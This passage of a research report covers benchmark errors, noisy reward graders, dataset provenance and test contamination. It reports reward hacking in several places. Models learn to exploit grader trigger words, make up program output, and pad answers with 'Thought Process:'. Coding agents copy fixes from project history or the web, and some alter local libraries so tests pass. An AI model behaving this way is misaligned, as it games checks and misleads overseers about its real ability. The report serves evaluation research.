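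| Model | All questions, original | All questions, HLE-Verified | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
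| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The ranking barely changes, but some gaps shrink. GPT-5.2 trails Gemini 3 Pro by 7 points on the original questions and by 5 on the revised set. The models' stated confidence also fits the corrected answers better. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, falls from 63 to 28.

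For most of the models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on corrected questions, as expected if corrected questions make up about 26% of the test and everything else stayed the same. This also suggests that the "all questions" scores still include the uncertain items.

The corrected questions are easier than the others, at least for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 Fast answers 43% of them correctly, but its overall score implies only about 24% on the rest. HLE's difficulty check probably explains part of this gap, because an easy question with a wrong key could pass it. The unchanged questions also include uncertain items, some of which may have wrong keys. The edits may also have made some questions easier.

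### When a small edit changes the question

One of the team's chemistry repairs clearly preserved the reasoning the question was meant to test. The question is about a complex of three proteins and three lipid molecules, and the molecular masses it originally gave contradicted one another. With the corrected masses, a solver can work out that each lipid weighs 1,501 daltons and identify it as cardiolipin.

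Another repair is harder to defend. An HLE question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a fast "draft" model proposes text and a "target" model accepts or rejects it. It asks what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly below 1, because graphics chips run the two roles with different routines, whose rounding errors differ. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, since the acceptance probability is

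min(1, P_target / P_draft)

and the two probabilities are equal in theory.

The new answer is correct for the algorithm, but the author may have wanted to test a model on how real hardware behaves. If so, changing one number turned an engineering question into one about a textbook formula. The team treated the original answer as a mistake, but the question could equally have been ambiguous. Adding "in theory" or "on real hardware" would have made the intended meaning clear.

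To check whether an edit has changed a question's purpose, a maintainer can show the old and new versions to a specialist who wasn't involved and ask what each one tests. The original author should also see the edit if possible. If the purpose has changed, the edited question should get a new identifier.

### Keeping an "uncertain" class

More than a quarter of HLE's questions ended up in the uncertain set. Zhai and colleagues kept them, with notes on each one, so other researchers can continue from where the team stopped.

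An "uncertain" label can reflect the limits of the reviewers as well as those of the question. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought answers were easier to verify. In engineering and the humanities, most of the problems that didn't pass the first stage were marked uncertain, and few were marked wrong. Different reviewers might have accepted many of the uncertain ones.

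Leaving out uncertain questions therefore changes the mix of subjects, and a model that is good at engineering may lose its advantage. Keeping them makes the score imprecise. Suppose a model answers 80% of the 1,811 certified questions correctly. Its score on all 2,500 is 58% if it gets every uncertain question wrong and 86% if it gets them all right. That range is too wide to distinguish leading models. It is better to report the score on certified questions and state how many questions each subject has lost.

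Difficult disputes can also stay unresolved in an uncertain class forever. Setting a review date for each item would help, as would giving priority to the subjects that have lost the most questions.

### ClinVar and its expert panels

Geneticists also have a category for uncertain cases. When a laboratory finds an unusual variant in a patient's DNA, it classifies the variant as pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign, or benign. Laboratories sometimes classify the same variant differently, so a patient's treatment may depend on which laboratory did the test.

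ClinVar, a public archive run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), shows these classifications side by side. ClinVar does not classify variants itself (Riggs, 2026). The submitting laboratories and expert groups do that, and a separate project called ClinGen organizes many of the expert groups. NCBI's *Review status in ClinVar* describes the stars that indicate how much review a classification has had.

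| Stars | What they mean |
|---|---|
| None | No classification, or one without published criteria and evidence (or a contact) |
| One | One submitter gave criteria and evidence (or a contact), or several did and disagree |
| Two | Several such submitters agree |
| Three | An expert panel has classified the variant |
| Four | A practice guideline includes a classification |

If submitters disagree, ClinVar lists the conflicting classifications instead of choosing one. *Major Causes of Conflicting Interpretations of Variant Pathogenicity in Rare Disease* reports that since 2018 ClinVar has counted a disagreement as a conflict only when the classifications fall into different groups (pathogenic, uncertain or benign), so a disagreement between "pathogenic" and "likely pathogenic" no longer counts. An expert panel's classification overrides those of ordinary submitters, whose records remain visible.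 Panels need ClinGen's approval, and NCBI's *Guidelines for Applying for Review Status in ClinVar* explains that their application details appear on the website so users can see who makes the decisions.

The stars measure the level of review, not correctness, so two laboratories that rely on the same mistaken paper can earn two stars. A benchmark could still use a similar scale, with one star for an item that only its author has checked, two for independent agreement, and three for a panel's ruling.

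Harrison and colleagues studied how four US laboratories tried to resolve their conflicting classifications of the same variants. The laboratories had 6,169 variants in common and disagreed on 724 (11.7%). They reassessed 242 of these, giving priority to the conflicts most likely to affect treatment. They shared unpublished data, explained their reasoning, and reclassified each variant independently under common guidelines. They resolved 211 of the 242 conflicts (87.2%), which raised their overall agreement from 88.3% to 91.7%.

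The team recorded the cause of 100 of the resolved conflicts. Most came from outdated or missing information more than from differences in judgment. In 36 cases, a laboratory had used outdated criteria, and in 33, one laboratory had data that another lacked. Another 17 conflicts no longer existed, because a laboratory had changed its classification without updating ClinVar. The other 14 arose because laboratories used public data differently.

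The laboratories resolved 92 conflicts in which one of them had called a variant pathogenic or likely pathogenic and another had not. In 68 of these, they agreed on "uncertain significance". Benchmark adjudicators should also be allowed to conclude that nobody knows the answer.

The remaining 31 conflicts were differences of judgment, since the laboratories now had the same data. The laboratories disagreed mainly about how to interpret laboratory experiments and how common a variant must be before it is unlikely to cause a rare disease. Harrison and colleagues recommend that specialists set more precise rules for each gene. This approach would treat many differences of judgment as missing conventions, which are easier to fix.

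Most variants never reach this stage. The four laboratories had submitted nearly 50,000 variants, but 88% of those variants had each been submitted by only one laboratory, so there was no second opinion among the four. A benchmark item that only its author has solved also lacks a second opinion.

Reviewing a variant took a laboratory one to two hours, so ClinGen now tries to resolve simple conflicts before they reach a panel. *ClinGen Curation of ClinVar* describes how ClinGen curators look for outdated or poorly supported submissions. The curators select one of 11 standard reasons for questioning a submission, and ClinVar notifies the submitter. If the submitter doesn't update the record within 60 days, ClinVar flags it. A flagged record stays visible but doesn't count toward the overall classification. ClinVar removes the flag if the submitter later updates the record.

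In its first year, the project flagged 4,020 records and resolved 82% of the conflicts on the variants concerned. Submitters questioned only 22 of the flags, and ClinGen removed 6 of those. This suggests that most of the flags were uncontroversial, although some submitters may have ignored the notice. The 6 removals are a good reason to allow appeals.

Wikipedia also settles disputes by asking for evidence, but nobody there has the final word on facts. Under its verifiability policy, an editor who wants to include a claim that readers are likely to challenge must cite a reliable published source. Editors may not add their own research. They first argue disputes on the article's talk page. If that fails, they can ask an uninvolved editor for a third opinion, go to a noticeboard where volunteers mediate, or invite the wider community to comment. The last step is the Arbitration Committee, elected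 by editors, but it generally rules on conduct, not content. When reliable sources disagree, the article can describe both views. A benchmark can copy the early steps, but someone still has to decide which answers its grader should accept.

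## Tracing and checking training data

Experts can check every item in a benchmark of a few hundred questions, but a training set may contain a hundred thousand items. Having people review that many coding tasks, at about $100 each, would cost $10 million. Developers therefore check samples and accept that some errors will remain.

One wrong answer key among 100,000 training items has almost no effect on the model, although one in a 200-question benchmark can move the score by half a point. Repeated errors in training data are more dangerous. If a supplier's instructions tell 50 chemists to use an outdated convention, thousands of items will contain the same mistake, and the model will learn it as readily as it would learn a fact.

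Errors in training data are also harder to correct than errors in a benchmark. A benchmark's maintainers can correct the answer key and recalculate the scores. A developer can delete a bad batch of training data, but training has already adjusted billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can reliably undo the changes caused by one batch. The dependable remedy is to retrain without the batch, starting from a copy of the model saved before it was used. This requires a record of which version of each dataset went into each training run.

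### Learning from an imperfect grader

Much expert data now goes into reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In the simplest version, the score is 1 if the grader accepts the response and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the grader rejects correct answers at rate f and accepts wrong ones at rate g, whatever the answers contain. A correct answer then earns 1 − f on average, and a wrong one earns g. The difference between them is:

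(1 − f) − g = 1 − f − g

With a perfect grader, the difference is 1. With f = 0.2 and g = 0.1, it is 0.7. Right and wrong answers receive the same average reward when f + g = 1, and wrong answers receive more when f + g exceeds 1.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what this does to GRPO, a widely used training method. The model writes several responses to the same question. Each response gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If one of four responses earns the reward, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

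Let p be the share of the model's responses that are wrong, σ the standard deviation of the rewards, and η the learning rate. Rad and colleagues' equation is:

rate of change of p = −η × (1 − f − g) / σ × p²(1 − p)²

Wrong answers become rarer as long as f + g is below 1. With f = 0.2 and g = 0.1, the equation gives about 70% of the normal learning speed when the model is correct half the time, but only 36% when it is correct 95% of the time. The slowdown grows as the model improves because the grader's false rejections of correct answers come to outnumber the model's few real mistakes.

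The equation also predicts that a noisy grader only delays learning, so with enough training the model ends up as good as it would with a perfect grader. In experiments with limited training, however, models trained with noisy graders scored lower. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists final scores from Rad and colleagues' coding tests. With 1 − f − g at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the grader's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 under a clean grader. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes an attempt to close such a gap by using more computing power to give two small models more attempts at each arithmetic problem, but the gap persisted.

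Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report much smaller losses in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems and sometimes reversed the rewards for a whole group of responses. This reverses the training update from that group, so if it happens with probability p, the average update is multiplied by 1 − 2p, which is 0.6 at a rate of 20%. At that rate, the final score was within one point of the result without reversals, although the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. Errors in the rewards for individual responses did more damage, and a rate of 10% lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

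These results don't show that a training set can safely have 20% wrong keys. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors tended to cancel out, whereas a wrong key stays wrong every time. Two of the three authors also work only for Handshake AI, which sells expert-written training data.

A developer can estimate f and g from a small expert check. Suppose a grader accepts 500 of a model's responses and rejects 500. Experts examine 100 of each and find 5 wrong answers among the accepted ones and 20 correct answers among the rejected ones. Scaled to all 1,000 responses, that is 25 wrongly accepted and 100 wrongly rejected. This makes 575 responses correct and 425 wrong, so f is 100/575 (17%), g is 25/425 (6%), and the reward difference is about 0.77. The developer has to repeat the check during training because the model's answers change, and the grader may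 make different mistakes on the new ones.

### Errors with a pattern

The factor 1 − f − g is correct only if the grader's errors are unrelated to what the model writes. If the grader has a consistent weakness, the model can learn to exploit it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer. They then added specific faults to the grader.

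| Fault in the grader | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | The model dropped the format and learned the arithmetic a little later |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Accuracy improved and then stalled below the clean result |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalled |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy fell almost to zero |

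The two trigger words affected accuracy differently because the model used them in different ways. It added "Certainly" to the beginning of a response, and the arithmetic that followed was mostly correct. To include "python", it pretended to run a program and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under a sound grader.

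The grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Few early responses contain "python", so an audit of them would find a low rate of false acceptances. In another test, a grader with errors on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while a grader with errors on both sides made more errors but caused only a plateau.

Similar failures happen with graders that nobody has tampered with. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which an AI judge tended to approve responses that opened as if they were about to reason. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Faults that the model can't exploit are much less harmful, since they slow learning or gradually reduce accuracy.

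The evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Larger models may find a grader's weaknesses sooner, but these studies included too few of them to tell.

### Wrong answer keys in training

A wrong answer in an answer key is also a systematic error, because training rewards that same answer every time. Some researchers had nevertheless reported that models learned almost as well from wrong keys as from correct ones. In one case, a model trained on answers that were supposedly all wrong came within 5% of the result for a model trained on clean data.

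In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) looked at 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software hadn't recognized an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data for these reasons, which left 12,769 problems with keys that really were wrong.

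A model trained on incorrect answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. When a tenth of the answer keys were wrong, the average loss across five tests was 1.5 points. Several training methods designed to tolerate noise did not recover the loss when half of the keys were wrong.

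The type of wrong answer used as a key also mattered. In the main experiment, the wrong answers came from the base model that Zhu and Kang trained, so they were mistakes it already tended to make. Training with random numbers as keys left the model worse than it was before.

The base model had probably seen much of MATH-500, so results on that test are hard to interpret. But the gap was about as large on two sets of contest problems, parts of which appeared after the model's last update.

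Zhu and Kang also studied human errors in BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. They and their helpers rechecked 600 of its training items and corrected 372 (62%). Across five models, training on the original versions gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

### Faults that benchmarks and training tasks share

Developers often build training tasks from the same public code, tests and answer-checking programs that benchmarks use, so the same faults probably appear in both.

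Gupta and Joshi's survey supports this. In one study, an automated attacker looked for fixes that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified and at least 25% of those in R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks. In another study, four configurations of popular software for checking mathematical answers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of correctly rewritten answers.

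If a developer uses the same grader for training and testing, and it accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training will encourage that answer and the test will give credit for it. A separately built grader for the final test would expose the fault.

The same flaw can affect a benchmark and a training set differently. Weak tests on a set of Python problems raised one model's training reward by 8.4 points but changed its accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. The tests did almost no harm in training, though they would have inflated a benchmark score. A flaw that barely affects a benchmark can also do harm in training, because a model that would rarely find a loophole in a single test run may find it during thousands of training attempts and then use it constantly.

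Repairs at the source often require few resources. In the study of Python problems, rewriting the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly accepted solutions. Another project used an automated loop to repair 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. When a grader's errors are mainly rejections of correct answers, a small second model can recheck only the rejected answers. One such model added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%.

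### Recording where a dataset came from

Developers can rarely afford to provide a citation for every answer in a training set, so they rely more on records that describe the dataset or its files.

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should have a datasheet, like the ones that come with electronic components. The dataset's makers answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and labeled it, what it is suited for, and who maintains it. For expert-written data, the answers could include the writers' qualifications and pay. A datasheet is easy for people to read but hard for software to process, and readers have to trust whoever filled it in.

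Croissant, which MLCommons released in 2024, is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. A Croissant file lists a dataset's name, license and files, and explains what each column contains. Programs can use these files to load the data or to find every dataset in a collection that lists no license, but they can't use them to check whether a listed license is correct.

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a model for recording a chain of events. Neither of the formats above is designed mainly for that. PROV's three basic elements are entities (things, such as an answer key), activities (things that happen to entities, such as a correction) and agents (the people, organizations or programs responsible). A record might show that a named chemist used a textbook passage to correct version 1 of a key on March 3, producing version 2. A program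 can follow these links to find every key the chemist changed. But anyone can write a false PROV record or leave out a step.

A cryptographic hash, a checksum that is very hard to fake, can rule out some kinds of false record. SHA-256, for example, produces a 64-character string, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same string. If a developer's copy has the published hash, it is the published file. The hash should be stored separately from the file, because an intruder who can replace one could otherwise replace both.

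A digital signature links a file to a person or organization. The signer uses a secret key to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that they read it.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | What the makers state about the dataset | Whether the statements are true and complete |
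| Croissant file | The same kind of facts in a form software can check for gaps | Whether each entry is correct |
| PROV record | Who is said to have done what, and in what order | Whether it happened that way |
| Hash | This copy matches the original | Who made the original, and whether it is any good |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved this file | Who holds the key, and how carefully they checked |

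A supplier can also use hashes to prove that an item was in a private dataset on a given date without revealing the other items. It hashes each item, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes the results, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it publishes on a dated public record. If there is a dispute later, the supplier can reveal the item and a few of the intermediate hashes, and anyone can check them against the published hash. The supplier needs to add random text to each item before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider who has a multiple-choice question could find the answer by trying each answer letter until the hash matches.

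### Audits of public datasets

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has checked the accuracy of public datasets' records. Its first audit, in 2023, covered 1,858 text datasets. Popular hosting sites listed no license for more than 70% of them, and more than half of the licenses they did list were wrong.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,916 datasets from 659 organizations. Researchers who knew each field traced every dataset to its original sources, sometimes through a chain of code repositories, websites and papers. They then compared the dataset's own license with the terms of those sources.

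Only about a quarter of the datasets had a license that ruled out commercial use. But more than 80% of the content, measured in tokens of text or hours of recordings, came from sources with restrictions that were missing from the datasets' documentation. For over 55% of the content, the dataset's license was inconsistent with the source's terms. A mismatch doesn't always mean using the data is illegal, since courts may not enforce every website's terms. These percentages depend heavily on a few very large sources. YouTube supplies nearly a million hours each of speech and video, and no other source reaches 100,000 hours.

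The audit also found a rapid rise in text written by AI. In 2020, there was less than 0.1% as much of it as text from online encyclopedias, and by 2024 there was 10% as much. The most common source was ChatGPT with no version given, which had contributed to 15% of the AI-generated datasets. If researchers later discover that one version of ChatGPT made a particular error, users of these datasets can't tell whether their data contains it.

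Longpre and colleagues checked the origins and permissions of datasets but not whether the content was correct, and a properly licensed dataset can still contain wrong answers.

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

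| Type of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers, the dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (fewer for small companies) |
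| User data | Whether the developer used any, and which services it came from |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it |
| Anything else, including human labels that the developer commissioned | A description in prose |

Developers report the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to list individual works or the exact mix of sources. The Commission left out these requirements to protect trade secrets and because the law requires only a summary.

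Expert-written data mostly belongs in the last row. A developer could apparently comply by saying in a few sentences that it paid specialists to write medical and legal questions. The template doesn't require developers to say who the specialists were, how anyone checked their work, or how many errors remained. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and the list of websites is more useful for that than an error rate.

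The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, for new models, and developers have until August 2, 2027, to publish summaries for older ones. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five against 242 criteria.

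The Swiss model family Apertus scored highest for transparency, at 93%. Phi-4's document scored 33%, and its answer to one question about training data was only that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information. Bria AI scored 87% even though its summary revealed little about its sources, because it trained only on licensed data and the template requires almost no detail about such data.

Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on August 24.

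Full compliance would still leave out information needed to judge data quality. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that laws like this one and a similar one in California won't produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind datasets stay hidden. For expert data, those would include the instructions to writers and the rules for rejecting their work.

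### Quality control at data suppliers

Developers buy much of their expert data from companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit specialists and pay them by the hour or the task. These companies don't usually publish their error rates, so outsiders know more about their methods than about how accurate the data is.

A supplier first checks the worker's identity and qualifications, and may ask for a diploma, hold an interview and set a test. These checks show that a qualified person opened the account, but someone else may do the work later. In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported on internal Scale AI documents about a program that was supposed to provide expert work for Google's chatbot. According to the documents, unqualified contributors had flooded the program with poor submissions between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale AI disputed the report and said it removed such work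 before delivery.

Suppliers also mix in seeded questions, whose answers they already know. If a worker must get at least 18 of 20 right, someone with 95% accuracy has a 92% chance of passing, while someone with 70% accuracy has only a 4% chance. The method fails if workers recognize the seeded questions and share the answers. If a seeded question has a wrong answer key, the supplier also penalizes experts who answer correctly.

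Before delivery, the supplier or the customer checks a sample. Suppose they check 50 items from a batch of 1,000 and accept the batch if at most one is flawed. A batch with 2% flawed items passes 74% of the time, and one with 10% passes 3% of the time. But a purely random sample can miss a single bad worker. If 20 people wrote 50 items each and one of them got everything wrong, only 5% of the items are flawed, and the batch has a 27% chance of passing. Checking three items from each person takes 60 checks and is certain to include some of the bad work.

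AI-written submissions are harder to deal with. In 2023, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL asked crowd workers to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A customer who pays for human expertise may therefore get another model's mistakes, attributed to a person in the provenance record.

Software that detects AI writing makes too many errors to be the only evidence that an expert used AI. Suppose a tenth of submissions are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of those but flags 5% of human work. Out of 1,000 submissions, it flags 90 AI-written ones and 45 human ones, so a third of the flagged submissions are human work. Records of typing and pasting help, as does a short call in which the expert explains the answer.

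The most expensive check is to have two people do the same task independently. BIRD used this check and brought in experts when the two people's queries returned different results. The comparison can't catch a misreading that both annotators share, and Zhu and Kang still had to correct most of their sample of BIRD.

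## Keeping test material out of training

A developer that buys chemistry questions from a supplier may receive some that are nearly identical to questions in a benchmark. This can happen even without copying, because two chemists who write about the same topic will sometimes write the same question. A model trained on those questions will get a benchmark score that overstates its knowledge of chemistry.

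Training on test material is one form of contamination, which is a model's exposure to test items, their answers or their sources before or during the test. Contamination can happen in at least six ways.

| What reaches the model | How it might happen |
|---|---|
| The item itself | A web crawl collects the benchmark's file |
| Only the answer | A crawl collects a project's code, including the fix that a coding task asks for |
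| The item's source | Training data includes the UniProt entry behind the granzyme A question |
| Discussion of the item | A forum thread about the noble gas question quotes the official answer |
| A near-copy | A supplier sells a question that takes the same steps to solve |
| The answer, during the test | An agent with internet access looks up the solution |

A password on the benchmark's file blocks only the first route. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) therefore classifies contamination by the safeguard that each type defeats.

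Exposure to a source during training spoils a question meant to test whether a model can work out the answer. It isn't a problem when the question tests factual knowledge, such as the length of granzyme A, which a model can learn from UniProt just as a biochemist would.

Near-copies of test items are harder to find than exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They counted a training example as a near-copy if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. In a 1% sample of the early training data and all of the later data, they found near-copies of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. The MBPP result is unsurprising, since one exercise is to flatten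 a nested list, which any large collection of code will contain.

They also measured the effect on scores by training Olmo 3 on near-copies of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. In a more realistic experiment, near-copies made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, and accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. These experiments show that near-copies can raise scores, but not that they raised a published score, because the team had found no near-copies of MuSR in Olmo 3's actual data.

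### OpenAI's memorization study

OpenAI first suspected contamination because GPT-5.2 solved 31 almost impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One of them comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a fact recalled from Django's release notes, that a parameter with this name had appeared around version 4.1.

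OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the replies contained. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much.

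All three models reproduced reference fixes or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Given only an identifier, Gemini wrote out Django's new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

One of OpenAI's other examples is weaker evidence of training on test material than it looks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code and their comment, which a fix removes from Astropy, an astronomy library. But those lines were in the project before the fix, so anyone attempting the task receives them. The reply could have come from memory of that particular issue and its fix or from general familiarity with a popular project, a distinction made in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025).

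The study shows that each of the three models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised its score. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model recalled. It also did not compare the results with tasks written after the models' training, which would have shown how often a good guess looks like recall. It chose models that don't reason at length before answering, and acknowledges that they probably differ in ability. A model that fails to produce a fix in 15 turns may still have seen it.

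### Answers copied during the test

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended next, had an additional leak. Its public project snapshots should have stopped before the fix but also contained the later history. An agent could display the fix with an ordinary command, or download it from GitHub if it had internet access.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, measured how often a model retrieved an existing fix. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. In 57% of them, the model had found the fix on the web, and in 9% it had taken it from the project's history. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor closed both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

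Retrieved solutions accounted for about 55 of the 87 points, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks by itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a model that had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them (68%).

Estimates of the leak's effect can differ widely for the same model. Jain puts it at under one point for Claude Opus 4.6, while *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports a fall from 57.5% to 50.6% when only later history was removed. Instructions may explain part of the gap, because they change how often a model looks at the project's history. In the second study, telling one small model to do so increased the benefit of the leak to 17 points.

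The leak also affected rankings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because models had copied solutions from the history. After a different test replaced it, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

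Closing the leaks took several attempts. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the old history and blocking GitHub's addresses, and warns that stronger models may find other workarounds. Dan and colleagues report that some agents without internet access did so by altering the local copies of software libraries that the tests relied on, which changed the grade without appearing in the submitted fix. Their new version allows connections only to the model and grades every fix in a fresh copy of the project.

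Under these rules, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired tasks. The rules prevent it from looking up fixes during the test, but the fixes were already public, and it may have memorized some during training.

### Searching for copies and planting markers

A developer can search its own training data for test items, as GPT-3's developers did by looking for any 13 consecutive words shared by a training document and a test. This kind of search finds exact copies, but it also flags harmless matches, such as a Wikipedia passage that a test question quotes, and it rarely finds near-copies. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published filters on the near-copies they had confirmed, and no single filter removed more than 6.5%. Together, the filters removed 11% of the near-copies of CodeForces items and under 1% of those of MBPP items.

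Filters can also miss exact copies. Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data, but the data for one training stage still contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The developers have since fixed this. Outsiders found the error only because the data was public, and most leading models' training data isn't.

A benchmark's makers can put a marker, a long random string that appears nowhere else, in every file. Cooperative developers then discard any document that contains it. If a finished model can complete the marker, it was almost certainly trained on a page that included it, though that page may have discussed the marker without containing the test. Filtering by marker also misses some test material, because someone who copies one question into a forum post usually leaves the marker out, and a near-copy never had one.

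Developers can measure the effect of contamination by deliberately introducing a small amount. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes inserting test items into the training data at known rates, chosen at random, and using the results to calibrate a correction to the score. The method uses up some test items and depends on the developer's willingness to measure contamination.

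### Writing a parallel test

Outsiders can write new questions like those in a benchmark and compare models' scores on the two sets. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models scored about the same on both.

A gap between scores on the original and new questions is evidence of contamination only if the two sets are equally hard, and questions written years later by other people may differ in difficulty. With 1,000 questions in each set and scores around 80%, random error alone can also produce a gap of three points.

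*Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that makers set aside a random part of every new benchmark, so that later auditors have a fair comparison. It notes that the widely used benchmarks MMLU, MATH, ARC and HellaSwag have no such set. Setting one aside at the start costs little, while commissioning one later is expensive and leaves the auditor having to defend the claim that it matches the original.

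A parallel test may still fail to detect training on near-copies of the test questions. On MuSR, training on near-copies of half the puzzles raised scores just as much on the other half. An auditor would therefore see no gap between such a model's scores on the published puzzles and on their secret counterparts. A test of the same skill in a different format might reveal this kind of training.

### The ordering test

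Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test for contamination using the order of a benchmark's questions rather than the answers. This order is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, whereas a model trained on the file may have learned the published order.

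The auditor joins the questions into one long text and has the model calculate how likely that text is. The auditor repeats this with the questions in m random orders. Then:

p = (1 + the number of shuffles at least as likely) / (m + 1)

A small p means that few shuffles scored as well as the published order, which would be unlikely if the model had never seen that order.

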